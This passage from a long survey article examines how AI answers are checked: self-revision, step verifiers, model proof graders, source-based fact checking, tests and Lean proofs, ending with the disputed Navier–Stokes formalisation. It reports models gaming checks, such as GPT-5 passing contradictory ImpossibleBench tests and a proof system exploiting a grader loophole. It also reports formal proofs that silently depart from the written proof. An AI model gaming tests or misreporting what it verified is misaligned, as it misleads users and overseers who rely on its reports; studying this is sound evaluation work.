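| Gemini 3 Pro | BBEH reasoning tasks, open answers | 80.9% | 82.3% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Logical formulas | 97.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0% |

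Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy hardly changed, yet revision changed whether the answer was right on about a quarter of the questions. (The figures for Phi-4-reasoning-plus are less reliable, because a token limit cut off about half of its first chains of thought.)

The wording of the request also affects how well models revise their answers. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same BoolQ answers. Average accuracy fell with all five, but least with a neutral instruction. When the instructions pushed models harder to change their answers, they turned more right answers into wrong ones than the reverse.

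Self-review worked best when the model could check its answer against explicit conditions. In the logical formulas test, a model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. These values are hard to find but easy to check, and revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average. Stav and colleagues also had language models rate how easy it is to check answers to each kind of BBEH task. Self-review tended to help more on tasks rated easier to check (a correlation of 0.65).

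A second pass has less to correct in reasoning models' answers, perhaps because these models already check their work while writing the first answer. They can also recover from an error without mentioning it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when errors were planted in chains of thought about school mathematics, DeepSeek's R1 models reached the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases while the planted error remained in the text. They corrected it openly in fewer than 6%. A critic who reads such a chain will find a real error that had no effect on the answer.

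### Do stronger models repair fewer of their errors?

Li asked three models to review their own wrong solutions to harder GSM8K problems. DeepSeek-Chat, by far the most accurate of the three, corrected 5 of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of 168 (27%) and Claude 3 Haiku 43 of 148 (29%). This difference may be due to chance, because with 30 errors DeepSeek-Chat's true rate could be anywhere between 6% and 35%. The gap was wider after up to three rounds of checking and solving again, when DeepSeek-Chat corrected 20% of its errors, GPT-3.5 68% and Claude 3 Haiku 61%.

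Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's. Most of DeepSeek-Chat's errors came from misreading the problem or from faulty logic. However, each model classified its own errors. The models also failed on different problems, since a model that solves 94% of a test gets only the hardest ones wrong. Comparing the models on problems that all of them missed would show whether the stronger one is worse at correcting errors.

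All three models are old, and results for newer ones are mixed. According to figures from Stav and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro corrected about 9% of its wrong open answers on BBEH, while four weaker models corrected 14% to 24% of theirs. On the logical formulas, it corrected all of its errors, and the others corrected 50% to 74%. A stronger model therefore does not always correct a smaller share of its errors, especially when it can easily check its answer.

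Li's results also show that the three tasks are only loosely connected. GPT-3.5 called 82% of its wrong solutions incorrect and Claude 3 Haiku only 10%, but the two models corrected similar shares. The 82% may overstate GPT-3.5's ability to detect errors, because Li showed the models only wrong solutions, so a model that called everything incorrect would have scored 100%. Li then gave each model its own guess about which step was wrong as a hint. This lowered the correction rate to 15% for GPT-3.5 and 13% for Claude 3 Haiku, perhaps because the guesses were often wrong. Li writes that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat corrected eight errors with them and five without.

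### Scoring every step

Developers can train a separate model, called a verifier, to judge whether an answer or a step is right, instead of asking a model for a critique. An outcome reward model scores only the final result, while a process reward model scores each step. Lightman and colleagues made process reward models widely known with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), for which people labelled individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems.

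*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels prefixes, each running from the start of the solution to a given step, to avoid having to label individual steps that inherit an error. In the catering estimate, the prefix that ends at step 1 is free of errors, and the four longer ones contain an error. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix does too, so a verifier that learns these labels learns to find the first faulty step.

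Human labels are expensive, so many developers label steps automatically with a method called Monte Carlo labelling. A model completes the solution many times from a given step, and a program labels the step by how often these completions reach the right answer. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, object that this measures whether a step could lead to a right answer, not whether the step is correct. If a model silently recovers from a planted error, as the R1 models did, and reaches the right answer in most completions, the method will label the faulty step as good.

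To compare whole solutions, a program has to combine the step scores into one number, usually by taking their minimum or their product. For example, a solution with 50 steps that each score 0.98 has a product of 0.36 and a minimum of 0.98. A solution with four steps that score 0.98 and one that scores 0.40 has almost the same product, 0.37, but a minimum of 0.40. As with stated confidences, the product is exact only if the scores are true conditional probabilities. If the scores are only rough, the product penalises long solutions for having many scores slightly below 1, while the minimum depends only on the weakest step.

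Step scores can add information to a judgement of the result. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a program tried to choose the best of an agent's eight attempts at general assistant tasks. Filtering the attempts by result and then choosing among the rest by step scores improved the selection for every agent. But all the methods remained well below 77.4%, the success rate from always picking a successful attempt when one existed.

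### How well verifiers locate the first error

ProcessBench, a test from 2024, contains solutions by various language models to mathematics problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions. The verifier has to name the first faulty step or report that there is none. As *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains, the main score combines accuracy on flawed solutions, $A_f$, with accuracy on correct ones, $A_c$:

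$$F_1 = \frac{2\,A_f\,A_c}{A_f + A_c}$$

A verifier that passes every solution has an $A_f$ of zero and therefore scores zero, however many correct solutions it passes.

This score depends heavily on how developers label the training data. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), verifiers trained with Monte Carlo labels averaged 27.7 out of 100, and those trained with labels from PAV, another automatic method, averaged 36.6. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also found that automatic pseudo-labels gave very low scores. The best verifier in its comparison was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had the most training on labelled steps.

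The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify, a harder test. Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify from 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems, most of which have no short answer to check a solution against. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps, and counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. The table gives F1 scores for three tasks.

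| Verifier | Judge the whole solution | Judge each step | Name the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.7 | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 64.9 | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2 | 18.4 | 2.5 |

Every verifier in the table was better at judging the whole solution than at identifying the first error, partly because rejecting a flawed solution counts as correct even if the verifier flags the wrong step. Weak verifiers failed mainly because they marked nearly every step as correct. None of these models is newer than 2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

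### Why most alarms can be false

A verifier that judges most steps correctly can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a derivation has 50 steps, one of them wrong, and a verifier judges each step correctly 90% of the time. On average, it will flag 4.9 of the 49 correct steps, and it has a 90% chance of flagging the wrong one. Only about 16% of its flags will point to the real error. If the verifier's mistakes are independent, a flawless derivation of the same length would pass without any flags only 0.5% of the time.

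Looking only at the first flag doesn't help much. If the error is at step 25, the verifier has to accept all 24 correct steps before it and then reject the wrong one, which happens about 7% of the time. For at least half of the flags to mark real errors, the verifier could wrongly flag no more than about 1.8% of correct steps.

One remedy is to check every step twice and keep only the flags raised both times. If the two checks make independent mistakes, this leaves 0.49 false alarms on average and catches the error 81% of the time, so about 62% of the remaining flags are correct. The second check adds nothing if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

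Tests can hide this problem because they contain so many errors. In Hard2Verify, 42% of the steps are wrong, compared with 2% in the example. If a verifier's error rates stayed the same, a much larger share of its alarms would be false on a mostly correct document than on the test.

### Grading whole proofs

In First Proof, expert referees decided whether a proof passed. Because experts are slow and expensive, several groups have tested whether a language model can grade proofs instead.

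For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), experts used a scale from 0 to 7 to grade 435 proofs that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for mathematics competition problems. The paper's automatic grader, ProofGrader, gives o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme, runs it five times and takes the median score. Its scores differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. It gave clearly too much credit to 10.8% of proofs and too little to 12.2%.

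ProofGrader tended to overrate proofs that used sophisticated methods or followed the structure of the marking scheme, even when their central claim was false. It sometimes treated a fatal error as a minor gap in justification. When it was too harsh, it often penalised an early misstep in an otherwise correct proof or deducted points twice for the same flaw.

The reference solution and marking scheme make grading much more accurate. A single run of o3 had an average error of 0.96 points with both and 1.68 without them. Without them, it overrated the worst proofs, those that deserved 0 to 2 points, by an average of 1.7 points. A new research problem has no marking scheme, so graders are likely to be less reliable there.

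*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 48 experts on more than 1,300 university-level proofs. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, and the experts passed 67.7% of them. The last column below, and the shares of sound proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick failed, are calculated from the published rates.

| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed | Flawed share of passed proofs |
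|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 27% |

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate is the closest to the experts', but only because the flawed proofs it passes and the sound proofs it fails partly cancel out. GPT-5.2 Pro, the most reliable grader, passed more than a third of the flawed proofs. The last column also depends on the share of proofs that are sound. If 10% were sound and GPT-5.2 Pro kept the same error rates, about 79% of the proofs it passed would be flawed.

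The experts took off points for missing assumptions and broken logical connections, while the models often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure. Scores from Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max had a weak positive correlation with the density of mathematical typesetting. The models' leniency also varied by subject. Llama 4 Maverick overrated proofs in combinatorics by 0.36 on average, but DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were harsher than the experts in complex analysis, where experts accept some steps without explicit derivation.

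Giving GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter marking scheme hardly changed its agreement with the experts. This is compatible with Ma and colleagues' results, because they compared having a marking scheme with having none.

### Can smaller models check proofs?

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models as judges of olympiad-level proofs that people had already graded. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This measure is the average of the share of sound proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. The smaller models were also less likely to give the same verdict on a proof three times in a row.

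Most of the gap came from the smaller models accepting flawed proofs about 13 percentage points more often. Sometimes a model repeated the faulty argument and approved it. At other times it supplied a missing argument itself and accepted the proof as if the argument had been there. One of the most useful prompts took advantage of this tendency by telling the model to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial.

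Strict instructions alone did not solve the problem. One prompt that required step-by-step checking led models to reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by up to 27%. This resembles the false-alarm calculation, in which a verifier that could wrongly flag any step rarely passes a long derivation.

Naik and colleagues had more success combining prompts that look for different faults. Their method makes 12 calls to the same model and accepts a proof if at least eight of them approve it. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the frontier models. Smaller models can therefore check competition proofs fairly well, though this takes more calls. The study did not include research-level proofs.

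### Proofs that satisfy only the grader

Many systems for writing proofs use a grader in a loop. One model writes a proof, a second copy of the model lists the proof's faults, the first revises it, and the process repeats until the grader accepts the proof. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how this loop can fail by settling on a flawed proof that both the writer and the grader judge essentially correct, which the paper calls a cognitive well.

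Chance alone can produce false acceptances. If a grader passes 5% of flawed proofs and the system submits 20 independent flawed drafts, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Feedback can make this worse, since each revision removes the faults the grader detected and leaves those it can't detect. Running the same grader several times helps little if it misses the same fault each time.

Dang and colleagues cite the case of a system that Yichen Huang and Lin Yang published in 2025. Luong and colleagues found that the system's own grader had given its solution full marks five times in a row on 28 of 30 olympiad-style problems. Most of these solutions were completely wrong according to a grader with access to a human solution. When Dang and colleagues ran the system once themselves, they found only one such false acceptance. The accepted text stated openly that it was not a complete solution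 and proved only partial results. Dang and colleagues think the model that wrote it had exploited a loophole in the grader's instructions, so the fault may lie more in this one prompt than in all systems that check their own solutions this way.

Their remedy is to test doubtful claims separately from the proof. A model turns each gap into its own statement, and copies of the model that have not seen the proof try to prove both the statement and its negation. If a copy proves the negation, the system tells the model writing the proof that its approach will not work. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system scored 55% on the same 30 problems. Without this stage, it scored 34.3% even with a large token budget.

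They also use a deliberately strict grader. On 1,000 graded solutions, it passed 17% of the flawed ones and rejected 26% of the good ones. A grader with access to a reference solution agreed with human scores more often overall, but it passed 32% of the flawed solutions. In a loop, rejecting a good proof usually just leads to another round of work, while accepting a flawed one ends the search. Dang and colleagues found that a more accurate but more lenient version of their own grader made the system worse.

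These safeguards were not enough for research mathematics. Referees rejected nine of the ten solutions that the system, Momus, produced for the second batch of First Proof, although technical faults during the run may have contributed.

Another response is to train the verifier along with the prover, so that it keeps improving as errors in the proofs become harder to find. DeepSeek did this for DeepSeekMath-V2 in 2025. According to Dang and colleagues, this model scored 61.9% on the same 30 problems at an estimated $3,000 per problem. It grades each answer 64 times in parallel, which they suspect is a defence against cognitive wells. Chen and colleagues point out that agents working on long tasks can score well in both training and evaluation and still be wrong if the signals used in each share the same assumptions. Joint training carries the same risk, so an evaluation needs a grader that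 played no part in the training.

### Is a different model a more independent critic?

Gonzalez and colleagues found that models scored proofs from their own family almost no higher than other proofs, after adjusting for the quality of the proof and the strictness of the grader. Ma and colleagues found that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each graded their own proofs least accurately, though o3 underrated its own. Gemini overrated its own proofs by 1.42 points on average and DeepSeek-R1's by 0.45. DeepSeek-R1 overrated Gemini's proofs almost as much as its own (0.96 and 0.99 points). All three graders overrated Gemini's proofs, perhaps because those proofs were more persuasive.

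A grader that shows no favouritism can still miss the same errors as the writer. Suppose two graders each pass 38% of flawed proofs. If their mistakes are independent, about 14% of flawed proofs will get past both, but if they miss the same faults, 38% will. Neither study reports how often two graders passed the same flawed proof. On short factual questions, Tan and colleagues found that different models tend to repeat different mistakes, which suggests that a second model would help. It may help less with difficult proofs, since Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence that models are poor judges of problems they can't solve themselves, and most models can't solve the hardest problems.

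## What can be checked against sources, programs and formal proofs?

A language model used as a critic may miss the same faults as the model that wrote the answer. An outside check compares the answer with something other than a model's opinion, such as a published page, the output of a program or a formal proof. It can be much stricter than a critic, but it tends to cover only part of a long answer. A language model also usually prepares the answer for the check, by splitting it into claims or translating it into code, and can introduce errors in doing so.

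### Splitting an answer into claims

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set out the basic method for checking a long answer against sources. A language model splits the answer into short statements that each contain one piece of information. A program then finds related passages in Wikipedia, and a model judges whether they support each statement. The score is the share of statements that are supported. Biographies written by ChatGPT at the time scored 58%.

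Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. Their program, SAFE, has four stages:

1. Split the answer into single claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. "She won it again in 1911" becomes "Marie Curie won a second Nobel Prize in 1911".
3. Drop claims that have nothing to do with the question.
4. Run several searches for each remaining claim and label it supported or not supported.

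The share of supported claims favours short answers, since an answer with one safe fact scores 100%. Wei and colleagues therefore also reward the number of supported claims, up to a length $K$ that the reader is assumed to want. With $S$ supported and $N$ unsupported claims,

$$P = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}$$

An answer with 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims has $P = 0.8$. If $K$ is 64, $R_K$ is 0.625 and the score is 0.70.

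SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. Wei and colleagues rechecked 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76. If that sample is representative, SAFE was wrong on about 7% of all claims, plus any where it and the annotators agreed on a wrong answer.

Errors of this size matter more as models improve. Obeso and colleagues' labelling procedure, which also searched the web, found 81% of planted errors but flagged 16% of correct names and dates. Suppose a report contains 100 names and dates, five of them wrong. At those rates the procedure would flag about four of the wrong ones and 15 of the right ones, so a report with 5% errors would appear to have 19%. If the two rates are known, they can be used to correct the average. For a flagged share $f$, the estimated error rate is

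$$\frac{f - 0.16}{0.81 - 0.16}$$

which turns 19.25% back into 5%. The correction doesn't show which of the 19 flags are false alarms. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 with thinking hallucinated about one sixth as often as o3 on the questions from both of these tests. With rates that low, a large part of what such a pipeline measures may be its own mistakes.

An unsupported claim may also still be true. ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8 of First Proof contains a claim that is probably true but unproved, and a pipeline of this kind could at best report that it found no source for it.

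### Do the cited pages support the answer?

With retrieval, the system searches for relevant documents before the model writes, puts them in the model's input, and usually asks the model to cite them. This should help most with facts that are rare in the training data, such as a birthday mentioned once, because the model can read the fact instead of recalling it. In *FActScore*, the search-based system PerplexityAI scored 71%, 13 percentage points higher than ChatGPT.

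A citation can fail because the source does not exist or because it does not support the sentence. The second failure takes much longer to find, because somebody has to read the source. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's citation check tested only whether sources existed, so it would have passed the citation for a theorem that ChatGPT wrongly attributed to a real paper by Larry Guth.

Wu and colleagues (2025) tested for the second failure on medical questions in *SourceCheckup*, published in *Nature Communications*. Even for GPT-4o with web search, the cited pages did not support about 30% of individual statements, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked difficult questions about court cases, research, medical guidelines and code over several turns of conversation. It required citations for factual claims and checked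 the claims against the full documents. The best combination it tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still hallucinated in about 30% of cases, and sources that did not support the claim remained a common problem.

Both studies used a language model as the judge. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists assessed around 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. None of these studies covers the models released since, and the questions in *HalluHard* were chosen to be hard, so today's rates on ordinary questions are probably lower. But even with retrieval, readers clearly still needed to open the cited page.

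Nor does it help with the parts of an answer that no page contains, such as the central step of a new proof.

### True claims that mislead together

Claim-by-claim checking treats an answer as accurate if each of its claims is. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes an exception, in which a biography combines facts about two people with the same name. Each fact has a source, but the person described does not exist. *FActScore* overrates such biographies because it checks each fact without checking whether they all concern the same person.

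The order of true statements can also mislead. "The company changed its supplier. Complaints doubled" suggests that the new supplier caused the complaints. If the complaints came first, the change was more likely a response to them. A program that checks the two sentences separately will pass both in either case. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a test called MontageLie by rearranging true statements into false stories. The checkers they tried distinguished these stories from faithful ones with an AUROC below 0.65. Omissions are even harder to detect because there is no claim to look up.

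### Removing doubtful claims until a target is met

Someone with a score for each claim, perhaps from semantic entropy or a search, could delete the claims that score badly. The difficulty is choosing the cut-off. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) adapts conformal prediction to this problem. Hobor and colleagues also used conformal prediction, to widen intervals that were too narrow.

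Take 99 calibration answers in which people have labelled every claim true or false. For answer $i$, let $r_i$ be the highest score that any false claim received, or 0 if the answer contains no false claims. A filter that keeps only claims scoring above a threshold $t$ removes every false claim from that answer exactly when $t \ge r_i$. Now sort the 99 values from smallest to largest. For $n$ calibration answers and a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest value, where

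$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.9 \rceil = 90$$

If the 90th value is 0.83, the filter deletes every claim with a score of 0.83 or less.

A new answer also has a value $r$, but it is unknown. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, this $r$ is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked from lowest to highest with the calibration values. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th calibration value, in which case the filter removes all the answer's false claims.

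The guarantee is that 90% of answers will contain no false claims after filtering. This is an average across questions, so the success rate can differ greatly between kinds of question. For example, a filter that succeeds on 98% of geography questions and 82% of medical questions meets the target if the two are equally common. The guarantee also averages over the choice of calibration answers. With 99 of them, a particular filter's true success rate will typically be within about three points of 90%.

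An empty answer counts as a success, since it contains nothing false. With 99 calibration answers and a tolerated error rate of 0.5%, $k$ would be 100, but there are only 99 values, so the only filter with that guarantee deletes everything. With less extreme targets, the filter can delete less. Mohri and Hashimoto report that they could guarantee 80% to 90% correctness while keeping most of the original text. The guarantee also depends on the labels. If people marked claims as true because a web page supported them, the filter controls the rate of unsupported claims, whether or not those claims are true.

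Derivations need a further rule. Suppose the filter gives a low score to step 2 of the catering estimate, 120 × 12 = 1,240, and deletes it. Steps 3, 4 and 5 contain correct arithmetic, so they may score well and stay. This would be worse than the original, because the reader would see a total of 2,024 euros without the faulty step and could no longer find the mistake.

Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) address this in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*. They draw a graph of which steps depend on which, and keep a step only if they also keep the steps it depends on. They then calibrate the threshold on what remains of each graph, so the 90% applies to derivations in which every remaining step is correct and justified. On two sets of mathematics problems, they reached 90% while keeping at least 80% of the claims. In the catering estimate, deleting step 2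 would also delete steps 3 to 5, leaving only "40 × 3 = 120 meals", which is correct but isn't the total the user asked for. The method also needs the right graph, and if the model misses a dependency, an unsupported step could remain.

### Recomputing with code

For arithmetic, a program is a much better check than another model. One line of code, (40 × 3 × 12 + 600) × 1.1, gives 2,244 euros for the workshop. In *PAL* (2022), Gao, Madaan and colleagues had a model write its reasoning as a program and had the computer run it. On GSM8K this scored 15 points above the much larger PaLM-540B, which did its own arithmetic in a chain of thought. Many assistants can now write and run code while answering.

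The computer calculates exactly what the code specifies. If the model misreads the request and applies the service charge to the food alone, the result is 2,184 euros, which is wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. Using code shifts the risk of error from the arithmetic to the formula, so the formula is worth checking first.

### Running tests

When the answer is a program, developers can run it on inputs whose correct output they know. A failed test usually means the program has a fault, although sometimes the test is too narrow. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' tasks, a patch had to use an exact setting name that the agent could not look up, so a sensible patch with another name would have failed.

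A passed test is weaker evidence. A program that omits the service charge on the room will pass every test in which the room is free. If a fault affects a share $q$ of inputs, $n$ random tests all miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$. For a fault that affects 1% of inputs, 100 tests miss it 37% of the time, and 299 tests are needed to bring that below 5%. Developers rarely choose tests at random, and good testers target likely faults. But when a model writes both the program and its tests, both may contain the same misreading of the task.

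In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined whether patches that pass SWE-bench's tests are correct. SWE-bench takes real problems from open-source projects and counts a patch as right if it passes a selection of tests. Almost 8% of the patches that counted as right failed the projects' full sets of tests. Nearly 30% behaved differently from the developers' own fix in some situation, though different behaviour is not always wrong. The researchers estimate that the published success rates were about six percentage points too high. Agents that overestimate their chance of passing the tests are therefore even more overconfident about having solved the problem.

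A model can also write code that passes the tests without doing the task. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed tests to contradict the written instructions, so a patch could pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time in one version.

### What Lean certifies

A formal proof covers every input, whereas tests try only some. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which a person or a model writes a statement and its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from definitions, earlier results and a few axioms. It would reject "120 × 12 = 1,240" however well the surrounding text read. The First Proof referees often complained about vague paragraphs at the hardest point of a proof. Such paragraphs would not pass in Lean, because a proof can't skip a step by appealing to "standard arguments".

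But the kernel checks only the formal statement, not whether it matches what the author meant. In Lean, the natural numbers start at 0 and subtraction stops at 0, so 0 − 1 is 0. Lean therefore accepts a proof that n − 1 is at least 0 for every natural number n, which is false in ordinary arithmetic when n is 0. A statement can also be empty because its conditions can never all be true at once, as with the result that Paul Nelson objected to in First Proof. Anything follows from such conditions, so Lean will accept the proof.

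*Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze, applies three checks to ten proofs that OpenAI released in August 2026. The first two are that the files don't contain "sorry", a keyword that lets an author leave a gap in a proof, and don't add axioms. Anyone can confirm both by searching the files and rebuilding the project, and the ten main files passed. The third is whether the formal statement matches the claim. A mismatch produces no error message, because the proof is still valid for a different statement. OpenAI made this check easier by listing its twelve main statements with their exact names in the code, so a mathematician has to read only those statements and the definitions they use.

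### How many of OpenAI's results have Lean proofs?

Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts have computer-checked proofs written in Lean. In an article republished by Information Age (2026), Melissa Lee writes that OpenAI claims to have formalised 300 of the main results. That is 42% of 722, so the two figures agree if each manuscript has one main result. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) gives a lower figure of 162 of 722 manuscripts, or 22%. This may be a count of families of related results instead, since 162 is 44% of the 372 families.

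According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain problems, and promised to record corrections as new versions while keeping the old ones public. Lee adds that not all formalisations are implemented correctly, and mentions the Navier–Stokes proof as an earlier case.

### The Navier–Stokes mismatch

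One of the Millennium Prize Problems concerns whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that they can. Its agents had found a vortex that becomes thinner and faster until its speed is infinite. By OpenAI's account, the agents needed about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 more to formalise and verify the result in Lean.

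The written proof is 166 pages long. Gregory Eyink, a mathematical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, said in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he did not think anyone had completely verified it, "certainly not on the human side". Mathematicians told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that they believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from it. The Lean proof was therefore the main reason to trust the written proof.

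In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that the written proof and the Lean proof do not match. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares two passages in detail. The first, Lemma 8.6, concerns a function $F$ on a two-dimensional torus (a square whose opposite edges are joined) and an operator $N$ that differentiates $F$ in a fixed direction. The lemma bounds $N^{-1}F$, the result of undoing $N$. To control $m$ derivatives of $N^{-1}F$, the written proof uses $m+4$ derivatives of $F$, while the closest Lean theorem uses $m+5$.

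The reason lies in how each proof adds up waves. Write $F$ as a sum of waves with frequencies $k$, where $k$ is a pair of whole numbers. Controlling $m+4$ derivatives makes the wave at frequency $k$ shrink like $|k|^{-(m+4)}$. Undoing $N$ can cost one power of $|k|$, and taking $m$ derivatives costs $m$ more:

$$|k|^{-(m+4)} \cdot |k| \cdot |k|^{m} = |k|^{-3}$$

In two dimensions such a sum is finite whenever the power is below −2, so −3 is enough. The Lean proof uses a power of −4, which requires one more derivative, so its estimate is weaker than the written one. Both estimates can be true, and the short argument for $m+4$ seems sound.

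The second mismatch is larger. To show that two solutions with the same data have the same velocity, the proof has to bound a term that involves pressure. The written bound depends only on the size of the difference between the two velocities in a certain region, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies. The written proof relies on a theorem from the literature about an operator called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof instead uses an easier fact about the same operator, which adds a derivative to the bound. Neither bound follows easily from the other.

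Bastounis and colleagues explain how a formal proof can come to differ from the written proof it is based on. A model receives a theorem already stated in Lean, together with a written proof, and revises its formal version of the proof until Lean's kernel accepts it. This process does not reward staying close to the written proof, so if a step is wrong or awkward to formalise, the easiest way to succeed is to replace it. They demonstrate this with small examples using GPT-6 Astra.

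| Theorem | Written proof | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 when x is at least −1 | Wrong: factors it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² | Right: uses the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1) |
| The square of a real symmetric matrix has a trace of at least 0 | Right: first changes to a basis in which the matrix is diagonal | Right: adds up the squares of the original entries |
| Solutions of Navier–Stokes can break down | Not fully checked by people | Accepted: differs from the text in at least two places |

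The first row is the worrying one for readers. The wrong factors give −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1, yet the user who submitted that argument would have received a Lean proof that compiles. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI said it withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign. A faithful translation into Lean would have exposed an error like this, but a model aiming only to produce code that Lean accepts might have corrected the sign in the code and left the error in the manuscript.

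A theorem can still be true when its written proof and Lean code don't match. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, and Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the company confirmed the discrepancy. If there are two proofs, the Lean proof supports the theorem but not the written lemmas that differ from it. Mathematicians who want to reuse those lemmas need referees to check them in the usual way.

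OpenAI described the code in its repository as formalising "the results presented in" the paper. That may be fair for the main theorem, but the cited code proves a weaker result than the paper's Lemma 8.6.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that translating mathematical text faithfully into code is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve in every case. Their result covers all possible mathematical texts, including ones whose meaning depends on unsolvable problems. A person can still compare one lemma with its Lean version, as they did. GPT-6 Astra described each of the two mismatches in just over three minutes, but the prompts specified the passage and included a warning that the translation was suspect. It is unknown how often the model would find a mismatch without that hint, or report one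 that isn't there.

Translating the Lean proof back into English would not settle the matter either, because somebody would have to check that translation too.

### Did Lean check the right statement?

People who only want to know whether a theorem is true can ignore the written proof, but they still need to check that the formal statement is the one they care about, because Lean can't check that. For example, the Navier–Stokes result is about the equations with an outside force acting on the fluid. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole".

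A similar dispute followed OpenAI's announcement on 26 October that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind modern particle physics. A committee of physicists first withheld the 1,147-page proof and later released Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a polemical blog post that doesn't examine the code in detail, objects that the code proves only a weak form of existence. The official description of the prize problem accepts that form only if the proof also establishes further properties of the theory, which, according to the post, OpenAI has not done. This objection would stand even if the code were entirely correct, because it concerns the difference between the formal theorem and the claim in the press release.

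Within hours of the release, other groups were using AI agents to turn the Yang–Mills code into readable documents. These documents will need the same comparison as the Navier–Stokes paper, except that here the translation is from Lean to prose.

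## Can training make models less confidently wrong?

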